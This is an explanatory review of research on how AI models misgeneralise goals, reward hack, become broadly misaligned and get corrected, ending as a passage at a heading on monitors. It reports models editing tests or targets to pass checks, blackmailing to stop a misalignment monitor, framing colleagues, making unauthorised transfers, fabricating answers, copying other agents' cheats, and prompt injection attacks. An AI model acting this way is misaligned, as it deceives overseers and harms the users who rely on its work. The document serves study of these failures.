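Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave a definition that applies to any learning system. Suppose that training selects a model *f*_θ, with weights θ, by its score *s* on the training data. Two different sets of weights may score equally well there and behave differently elsewhere. A model is capable of a task in some setting if developers could quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a new model from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the test setting:

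- the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, which *s* expresses;
- its behaviour is not consistent with that goal; and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The first condition excludes plain incompetence. One of the experimenters' agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert player. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which was incompetence. When they replaced the expert with a player that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and collected repeated penalties, scoring worse than if it had done nothing.

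The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to know that its operators want something else. The CoinRun agent was not rogue, since nothing suggests that it could tell what its designers wanted, though a more capable system might be able to.

### The same failure in language models

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) applied the CoinRun design to language models. They trained models from three families on multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. A small Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights answered about 67% of the test questions correctly after ordinary training. After training with the answer always at A, it chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, which is close to chance.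 Some larger Qwen models stayed accurate after the same training, but a Llama model with 8 billion weights chose A 94% of the time, so size alone did not determine which models failed.

Some of the models still worked out the right answer and then picked the wrong letter. In a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, an AI judge found this on 66% of questions, while a stricter check for the correct number in the reasoning found it on 19%. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have approved many of those answers.

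The habit also spread beyond mathematics. Mishra and colleagues gave the smallest of these models a choice between a harmful act and honest work. It chose the harmful act in 84% of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. This was a single question, but it shows that an irrelevant habit can lead a model with no preference for harm to choose a harmful act. Further training with shuffled answers removed the habit from some models on mathematics but often left it in place on other subjects, so a developer who retested only mathematics could have concluded that it was gone.

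Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built models that generalise badly. They trained a small model to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. The model answered as each character about half the time. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone raised its accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero.

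A simple calculation explains the result. Let *wᵢ* be the probability that the model acts as character *i*, with *wᵢ* = e^(*ηᵢ*) / Σ e^(*ηⱼ*), and let *rᵢ* be the average reward that this character earns in training. The model's overall average reward is *r̄* = Σ *wᵢrᵢ*. Training that climbs the gradient of *r̄* changes each *ηᵢ* at the rate

*wᵢ*(*rᵢ* − *r̄*)

Characters that receive less than the average reward become less common, until only those with the highest training reward remain. Their behaviour outside training doesn't affect which ones remain.

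The setup is artificial, so it shows only that such a failure can happen. But that possibility limits how far training can be relied on to prevent rogue behaviour. If a model can distinguish training tasks from real ones, improving its behaviour on training tasks may not improve its behaviour on real ones, and may make it worse.

Agents that use software tools also depend heavily on what their training covered. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to imitate successful runs, and another by reinforcement learning. Both became nearly perfect in an unchanging environment but got worse when it changed. The version trained by reinforcement learning usually coped better, but neither handled a case where two tools had to run in the reverse of their usual order.

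When an essential tool failed and had no substitute, the right response was to refuse. The imitating version almost never refused, and treated the error message as a normal result. The other version often wrote that the tool seemed unavailable, and then made up an answer. Every task in its training had been solvable, so it had earned rewards only by giving answers.

Lv and colleagues then replaced 30% of the imitation data with altered examples. The first three columns of figures show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an unchanged environment. The last column shows how often the model refused when it should have.

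| Examples added to the training data | A familiar tool is now off limits | A tool redirects the agent to another | Tools must run in reverse order | Refusals after a fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Unexpected feedback from tools | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Unsolvable tasks | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Reworded tool names and descriptions | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
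| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Training on each kind of example mainly fixed similar failures. For instance, learning to refuse after a fatal error did little to stop the agent from using a tool that its description prohibited. These results are encouraging for preventing accidents that developers can anticipate, but they give less reason to expect protection against misbehaviour not covered by the examples. The evidence comes from one small model in an artificial environment.

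### Noticing the unfamiliar and asking for help

Developers can't anticipate everything, so an agent could instead recognise when a situation is unfamiliar and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using a CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the right. Whenever a detector flagged a situation, an expert agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins chose the next move. Five of the detectors measured how uncertain the agent was about its next move. Two others applied an established anomaly-detection method to either the screen or the agent's internal activity.

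The agent did better with every detector than with no help. But the five detectors based on uncertainty mostly triggered requests for help at the right-hand wall, after the agent had already passed the coin. Asking for help at random moments worked significantly better than using those five, and about as well as using the anomaly detectors.

The researchers traced the problem to the agent's internal activity, which apparently contained no representation of the coin. A detector relying on that activity therefore could not tell whether the coin was there. As a theoretical benchmark, they trained two further systems directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. One used the screen, and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other used only the agent's internal activity, and asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when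 it was present (6.1%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where a coin often happened to be.

Benjamin Plaut, a co-author, has since reported that the sophisticated detectors did worse than a simple rule of asking for help after working on a level for a while without solving it. That rule suits a game in which pursuing the wrong goal mostly wastes time, but it would not have helped PocketOS, whose database disappeared within seconds.

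Detectors do better when dangerous situations look different from safe ones. *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that tests when an agent should defer to an expert, found that some detectors came close to the best achievable result in three environments, including a grid where a wrong step led into lava. No method came close in simulated tasks where a robot handles objects.

Plaut also worked with Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell on what an agent could achieve by asking for help if it could measure unfamiliarity well. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees rely on trying everything, which is unacceptable if a mistake can be irreversible. Their algorithm records what a mentor did in past situations. Roughly, when the agent is about to do something the mentor has not done in a similar situation, it asks first. They proved that, as time goes to infinity, the agent's performance approaches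 the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero.

The proof assumes that the mentor is always available, that the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, and that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in very similar ones. The last assumption can be hard to satisfy in CoinRun, where the coin takes up only a few pixels, so two almost identical screens can call for different moves. Plaut and Sarah Liaw later removed the need for a mentor, but their algorithm needs a fallback action that is always safe, such as doing nothing, and relies on stronger assumptions overall.

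Asking for help may reduce accidents without restraining a rogue system. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He intends the method as part of training an agent to have the right goals, not as a way to catch one that already has the wrong goals.

Plaut and colleagues told language-model agents in the instructions that they could quit, and should do so if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. This raised safety by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

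However, noticing a problem is often not enough. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should go ahead with the first task in each pair, but should refuse or ask on the second because of a single change, such as a conflict between two sources or a missing safety check. An agent scores only if it gets both right, so always acting or always refusing earns zero, and acting at random earns at most 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%. Companies have since released more capable models, but the study gives some reason to doubt that capability alone solves the problem, because a model that succeeded at the first task of a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the second.

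When the reason to stop emerged during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received that information from a tool. Two models acknowledged that the tool for a required check was missing and then made unauthorised $500 transfers in the simulation. A permission limit on transfers would have prevented this, but a better detector would not have.

### Ordinary questions, asked repeatedly

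Models also sometimes make mistakes on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each made up of an original and three close variants. Google researchers put each question to 18 models six times. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average probability of answering all four questions in a group correctly four times in a row was only 85.8%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

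The second measure scores each question by the probability that 4 tries drawn from the model's 6 are all correct. If *c* of the 6 are correct, this is C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4), where C counts the possible selections. One mistake in six gives 5/15, which lowers the question's score by two-thirds. Multiplying the four results gives the score for the family. Small differences therefore grow, and Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try but by 29.4 points on whole families. GPT-6.2 Astra had about 1.7 nines of reliability for a single answer and 1.1 for a family.

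These figures overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly in one attempt without tools. But the results show that a model with a high average score can still fail often across many repetitions, which is how a company uses an agent.

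Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved misreading an image, such as miscounting partly hidden objects, and look like ordinary incompetence. In another 8%, which were more like the CoinRun failure, the model answered a familiar version of the question, such as a well-known riddle, and overlooked the detail that had changed.

### Inputs chosen by an opponent

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise the day's emails, and one email contains an instruction to forward private files. The agent receives the user's request and the email as text in the same context, and it may treat both as instructions.

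An attacker who uses prompt injection intends the resulting harm, so it is not an accident. It is not rogue behaviour either if the agent takes the injected instruction for a genuine request. Prompt injection is still useful evidence about robustness, because it tests a safeguard against an opponent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes AgentDojo, a widely used prompt injection test, as measuring only whether injected instructions change the result of a task or cause a security violation. A good score therefore doesn't show that the agent has the right goals.

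How well a defence performs in tests also depends on whether the attacks adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Their attacks overcame most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had found attack success rates near zero. Those evaluations had mostly used attacks that did not adapt to the defence. Relying on such attacks is much like testing a safeguard on accidents rather than on a system that is trying to defeat it.

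Text can also mislead an agent when nobody intends it to. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) studied agents in a simulated stock-trading job. Recent models were robust on their own, but they often drifted from their assigned goal when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. An agent that relies on another's notes may therefore need protection even without an attacker.

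Adversarial training, the standard preparation for hostile inputs, alternates between finding a model's failures and correcting them. For small changes *δ* to an input *x* with the correct answer *y*, the aim is to find weights *θ* that achieve

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* in *Δ* of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

where *L* measures the error and *Δ* is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The inner maximum stands for the attacker and the outer minimum for the developer. The training can be no better than the search for bad inputs, and it promises nothing about attacks outside *Δ*. For language models, nobody can list all the sentences that an attacker might write.

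Experiments with Go programs showed how difficult it is to make a system withstand hostile inputs, even under favourable conditions. KataGo plays far better than any human, but in 2022 researchers trained an opponent that beat it in more than 97% of games while playing poor Go by normal standards. KataGo's best-known weakness was that it failed to defend groups of stones arranged in a ring until it was too late. Human experts could learn to exploit this too.

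In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tried three defences: training on hand-made examples of such positions, repeated rounds of adversarial training, and a different kind of neural network. Some protected against known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring, so the programs had learned to handle particular examples but not to overcome the general weakness.

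In CoinRun, including a few levels with a misplaced coin in training was enough to improve behaviour greatly, because the test levels were of the same kind and nobody was choosing them to defeat the agent. In Go, by contrast, each new opponent could search for weaknesses that the last round of training had missed. A capable system with a wrong goal might be more like the Go opponent, although it would usually have far fewer chances to practise against a safeguard.

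### Graders as targets

The main proposed link between this research and rogue behaviour is Hendrycks's argument that a model in training will exploit flaws in the AI model that grades it. The model in training thus acts as an adversary to its grader, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. It also acts as an adversary to a monitor if developers penalise it whenever the monitor raises an alarm.

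Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested part of this idea. They used a large AI grader as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller graders to imitate it, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller grader's score kept rising. The large grader's score rose at first, peaked and then fell. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one that the smaller grader preferred, the large grader's score roughly followed

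*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* measures how far optimisation has moved the model's answers from their starting point, *α* reflects the early improvement, and *β* reflects the growing harm from exploiting the grader's errors. The score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), after which further optimisation makes the answers worse. Larger graders and graders trained on more data gave better results.

This supports the claim that better graders allow more optimisation before quality falls. But the experiment measured answer quality, not whether a model would knowingly act against its operators, so it is still largely an inference that robust graders reduce rogue behaviour. A robust grader also can't prevent every wrong goal. The agents in CoinRun and the multiple-choice experiment went wrong even though every reward they received was correct.

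## Experiments on closing loopholes and correcting bad behaviour

Unlike the CoinRun agent, language models that learn to program often earn rewards for code that doesn't do what the user needs, because such code can still pass an automatic test.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a small task that separates passing from succeeding. A model receives several numbers and has to combine them by ordinary arithmetic, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It works with two files, one for the problem and one for the test, and it can change both. Let *R*_proxy be 1 if the test reports success, and *R*_true be 1 if the arithmetic is actually right. The researchers rewarded the model for *R*_proxy and kept *R*_true for their own measurements. An attempt counts as reward hacking if

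*R*_proxy = 1 and *R*_true = 0

One model learned to change the target to a number it could reach. Another learned to change the test so that it approved everything.

Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, and the others got better at the arithmetic. Khalifa and colleagues then added an earlier stage, in which models imitated about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They kept only solutions that passed the test, which is common practice, but the cheating solutions passed too and made up 1.2% of the set. After this preparation, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights that had previously trained without cheating ended up cheating on more than 96% of problems, and it got worse at the real task as it cheated more. A Llama model of similar size hardly cheated, so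 the contaminated data doesn't have this effect on every model.

The immediate damage from reward hacking is work that looks finished but isn't, which can affect a customer who relies on the software much as an accident would. Taking a shortcut that the model knows its operators have forbidden is also a mild form of rogue behaviour. The larger worry is that learning to cheat on tests could change how a model behaves elsewhere.

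### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the first example, in which models trained to write insecure code went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward hacking in the company's own training tasks could have a similar effect.

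Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated that experiment on a public model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems whose tests contained wrong answers. The instructions described two ways to cheat, which were ending the program before the tests ran and recognising the test inputs to return the expected outputs. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, with five runs for each condition. As a control, they trained other copies on patched tasks where neither trick worked.

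They measured misalignment in three ways:

- In Petri, an automated audit, another AI model put the trained model through 101 scenarios. A judge scored its conduct on eight scales, such as deceiving users unprompted and cooperating with human misuse.
- In Monitor Disruption, the model learned that a company was about to introduce a system that could detect misalignment, and had information it could use to blackmail someone into stopping this.
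- In Frame Colleague, the model was a trading assistant whose role would grow if one more human manager was caught breaking the rules. It had an opportunity to fabricate a violation.

The overall score was the average of the eight Petri scores, *P*₁ to *P*₈, and the rates of misaligned conduct in the other two tests, *M* and *F*:

*S* = (*P*₁ + … + *P*₈ + *M* + *F*) / 10

Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. Patching the tasks prevented both the cheating and the rise in misalignment.

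The size of the effect depends heavily on Monitor Disruption, a type of scenario that critics consider unrealistic. Cheating spread only a little according to the other nine measures, whose average rose from 0.265 for the original model to 0.298 after it had learned to cheat.

Other models responded less consistently. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) describes similar experiments at the UK AI Security Institute on four public models. All four learned to cheat when their instructions described the tricks but told them not to use them. Among the runs with the worst misalignment, the average rate was between 4.0% and 6.4%. Most of this came from one or two tests, and one model framed a colleague in 27% of trials. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, barely changed.

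Part of the difference may come from how strictly the researchers judged the answers. Golechha and colleagues found that earlier versions of the tests had counted some garbled or evasive answers as misaligned, so they used a judge that required clear evidence of bad intent. They also suspect that their models had memorised three easy tricks without becoming generally inclined to exploit flaws. On this evidence, reward hacking can lead to wider misalignment but often doesn't.

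A developer doesn't need to settle that question before closing loopholes, because they already lead to software that only appears to work. But loopholes are hard to find. A model in training may try many thousands of solutions, and it can still earn a reward by exploiting any flaw the developers missed, much as new opponents kept finding weaknesses in KataGo. Checking the training data with the same faulty test doesn't help, as the o4-mini solutions showed.

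### Permitting the behaviour during training

Some developers also try to stop cheating from spreading to other behaviour without preventing the cheating itself. In inoculation prompting, they tell a model during training that an undesired behaviour is acceptable there. MacDiarmid and colleagues' explanation is that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character. Rewarding cheating that the instructions forbid may therefore strengthen a general tendency to misbehave, but cheating no longer implies bad character when the instructions permit it.

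Jose and Stastny tried two inoculation prompts. One told the model that its only goal was to make the grading script pass, and the other asked it to cheat so that the developers could learn about flaws in their tasks. The models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in their experiments, and that Anthropic had begun using it to train Claude.

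Inoculation reduced the wider misalignment but did not make the code work, so it served only one of its two intended purposes. A developer who looked only at cheating rates would conclude that it had failed.

Golechha and colleagues got a conflicting result. They trained Olmo-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, under six prompts, ranging from requests to cheat to prohibitions on cheating. It learned to cheat under all of them, but misalignment in Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague was highest with the inoculation prompts. However, they did only one run per prompt, and runs can differ considerably even under identical conditions. For example, the overall scores of Jose and Stastny's five ordinary cheating runs ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. Golechha and colleagues also used a training setting that in later runs tended to produce less misalignment, which left less for inoculation to prevent.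 Commenters on their post agreed that the low rates and wide error bars make the result hard to interpret.

Jose and Stastny's result is therefore better evidence, though it comes from one model and one set of tasks. Replications with several runs on other models would be more useful than further argument about the Olmo result.

### Teaching a model to approve of cheating

An inoculation prompt works only if the developer controls the instructions during training. Jose and Stastny tested whether a model could instead learn the same attitude beforehand and so be protected in later training too. They generated about 56,000 documents, including invented magazine articles, that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in AI training. They then trained Llama on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones.

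The documents seemed to work, as the model described reward hacking favourably, maintained this view when challenged, and approved of examples of its own cheating. But during reinforcement learning on the flawed tasks, it learned to cheat sooner and became more misaligned than models that had never read the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all above the highest of the five ordinary cheating runs.

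With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance, so the researchers used a permutation test. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into a group of four and a group of five. If the documents made no difference, each division would be equally likely, and the probability of the observed one, in which the group of four had the four highest scores, would be 1/126, or about 0.008. This is good evidence that the two conditions differ, but not that other models would react the same way.

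Some of the difference arose before the model had learned to cheat. The documents alone raised its rate in Monitor Disruption from almost 0 to about 0.9, which adds about 0.09 to the overall score. The other nine measures separate the two effects more clearly:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
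| Llama trained on approving documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

On the patched tasks, the model trained on the documents reached only 0.334, so closing the loopholes prevented most of the increase, even in a model whose outputs described cheating favourably. Inoculation prompting still helped, although one of the two prompts worked unreliably.

Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create new associations but don't easily override old ones. In a further experiment, they trained the model on documents linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that outcomes determine whether an act is right. After learning to cheat, that model gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions, as the documents would lead one to expect. The association between cheating and bad character was presumably there already, and the documents may even have strengthened it. A larger or more carefully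 designed set of documents might do better. But the model whose answers seemed most accepting of cheating changed most after learning to cheat, which is a reason not to rely on a model's stated values.

### Diluting bad examples and correcting them afterwards

In real training, bad examples are usually a small part of a much larger body of harmless data, and developers who notice a problem may add good examples later. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether mixing in harmless data or adding good examples later removes emergent misalignment.

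The researchers trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on mixtures of insecure code and helpful answers to ordinary questions. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each question. In a second version, a preliminary instruction asked the model to put its answer into a Python code template, which made the prompt look more like the insecure-code examples. The questions still had nothing to do with programming.

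| Training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers, code-like prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning misalignment that standard tests miss because it appears only when a prompt resembles the bad training data. The template affects whether the misbehaviour appears, but when it does appear, it is as broad as in ordinary emergent misalignment and isn't limited to code.

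In the original research on emergent misalignment, GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% of the time on code-like ones. Compared with those figures, diluting the insecure code with good data reduced both rates, but it reduced the rate on ordinary prompts, which developers normally measure, by far more.

A test's result can therefore depend mostly on its choice of prompts. If a share *f* of them is code-like, the GPT-4o model with 20% insecure code has an overall rate of at most

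22.3% × *f* + 0.4% × (1 − *f*)

The overall rate of misaligned answers is below 0.4% in a test with no code-like prompts and about 11% in a test where half of them are. Nearly all of a programming assistant's prompts could be code-like, which would bring the rate close to 22%. That figure may not apply to everyday use, because the researchers chose open questions that give a misaligned model many opportunities to produce harmful answers. But finding little misalignment in general conversation would still be poor evidence that a programming assistant is safe.

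The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a set of recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When a question about being bored on a road trip was changed to be about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Training on good examples afterwards left much less conditional misalignment than mixing them in. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless and honest answers. With the full 10,000, misalignment almost disappeared on ordinary prompts and fell to 0.41% on code-like prompts. That was still about ten times the rate on ordinary prompts, and the original GPT-4o had a rate of zero. But 0.41% is only about 10 misaligned answers in 2,400, nearly all of them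 to two of the eight questions.

These small experiments trained models to imitate examples, not to earn rewards. A result from Anthropic's more realistic training suggests that the problem also arises outside such set-ups. After MacDiarmid and colleagues' models learned to reward hack, safety training based on conversations removed their misalignment in conversational tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests of the models as agents.

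### When the inoculation prompt becomes a trigger

Inoculation can also leave conditional misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction that described this as the intended behaviour. When they gave GPT-4.1 the same instruction at test time, it gave misaligned answers to some unrelated questions. The rate was 21.6% when another model had generated the wrong answers used in training, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had generated them itself.

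One experiment used a data set that can lead a model to adopt Hitler's identity, together with an inoculation prompt about taking on unexpected characters in role play. Most of the inoculated models rarely or never identified as Hitler without the prompt, but with it they did so almost every time. An instruction with the opposite meaning, never to adopt unexpected characters, also triggered the identity in some models. A developer could not have found that trigger by listing dangerous requests.

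It is uncertain how far these findings apply to Anthropic's use of inoculation. Anthropic used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and its models wrote out their reasoning. Both features reduced the problem in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the original instruction was 18.4% after training on another model's answers without reasoning, and 3.1% after training on answers with reasoning. Neither feature reliably removed the problem across models, and the experiments did not include full reinforcement learning. Inoculation may still be worth using, but developers should test the resulting model with the inoculation prompt, with variations on it, and without it.

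### Training on the test and training on reasons

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas where they were about to lose their role or fail at their goal. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of correcting this. The most direct was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

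When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, misbehaviour on the test fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training directly on such dilemmas did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, and it made the test less useful for detecting the misbehaviour that remained.

Another set of examples, in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, generalised better. The model had no goal to protect and no opportunity to sabotage anything, so the examples were quite unlike the tests. Even so, training on 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The advice also led to better behaviour in a broader audit.

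The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than before training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models often need to learn why an action is right as well as see examples of it. This is plausible, though they acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

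Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. In one experiment it reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and in another the benefits of such documents survived later reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny's documents may have failed because they tried to make a dubious act seem acceptable, whereas Anthropic's encouraged good conduct. Jose and Stastny's later training also rewarded cheating, while Anthropic's rewarded harmless behaviour.

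More varied training data also helped, as it had in CoinRun. The researchers added more varied instructions and tool descriptions to safety training based on harmful requests in conversation. Behaviour in the agent tests improved faster, even though the tools were never useful for the requests.

Anthropic's released models followed a similar pattern. The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training instead. The two models may also have differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

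Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its tasks encouraged it. They say developers also need rewards consistent with the constitution. Developers who teach a model good reasons therefore still need to close loopholes.

These results differ largely because the measures acted on different things. Patching the tasks removed the reward for cheating, so neither the cheating nor the wider misalignment developed. Diluting bad data and training on test-like cases corrected the behaviour that developers could see, but sometimes little else. Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning carries a similar risk. Inoculation reduced the wider misalignment but left the visible defect in place. A fall in a model's cheating rate is therefore weak evidence about its wider conduct unless developers know what caused the fall.

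The evidence for this pattern comes from only a few models, short training runs and mostly fictional test scenarios, and another AI model often judged the answers. The evidence that patching lowers both risks is the most straightforward, because researchers compared patched and unpatched versions of the same tasks, but they knew exactly which loopholes to close.

### Cheating that passes from one agent to another

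Developers increasingly run agents in teams that share their work. A model that rarely cheats alone might learn to cheat from other agents' solutions, without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade getting round the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

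When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier solutions, each marked as accepted or rejected by the automatic check. Of the agents that saw a cheat that the check had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The label seems to have acted partly as permission. In one experiment, 96% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, but only 68% did when they were also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. A single sentence in the instructions also made a large difference, even when agents had no example to copy. When lone agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed that sentence from the instructions of agents in teams with empty records, 4 of 68 did.

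Rejecting cheats only partly stopped cheating from spreading between agents. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each solution, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 (34%) cheated, although nearly all the cheats they saw were labelled as rejected. The reviewer could presumably have rejected most of the copies too, so few would have got through. But agents would still have wasted effort on them, and each copy would have given the reviewer another chance to miss one. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

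Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid used no acceptance labels and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

Warnings worked best when they came early. In the networks, messages from honest agents about the faulty test kept cheating to 12% after three rounds. After a warning in smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted the cheat.

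This spread differs from emergent misalignment because the models' weights never changed. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem went on to cheat on a second problem, whose record was empty. The rate was 32% among agents whose first problem also had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Starting again with a clean record may remove much of the effect, but it would not help if training had changed the model itself.

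The models also differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But a model that resists one kind of cheat may not resist another. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, gave models ten solutions from an agent that had learned to cheat in training. The older Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat in about 85% of its submissions when the cheat looked like ordinary testing code, but in only about 19% when it was cruder. GPT-5.5 almost never copied either kind, whereas most of the OpenAI models in Vaid's study cheated readily after seeing an accepted example.

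Both studies used only programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often such chains begin in working systems. They are still a reason for developers to test agents in teams as well as alone.

Code review reduced the number of cheats that reached the final product in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but separate reviewing agents also rejected some genuine solutions. Vaid suggests that systems accept work only after it passes tests that the agents can't read. An agent could still copy a cheat that passes the visible tests, but it would be less likely to find one marked as accepted in the record.

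## Experiments on monitors that read actions, reasoning and internal activity

The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments read each finished solution. A monitor can also read the commands an agent issues, the reasoning it writes before issuing them, or the numbers inside its neural network as it works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expects effective monitoring to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, according to its *Technical primer* (2026). Whether a single monitor can detect all three depends largely on what it reads.

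### What each kind of monitor can detect

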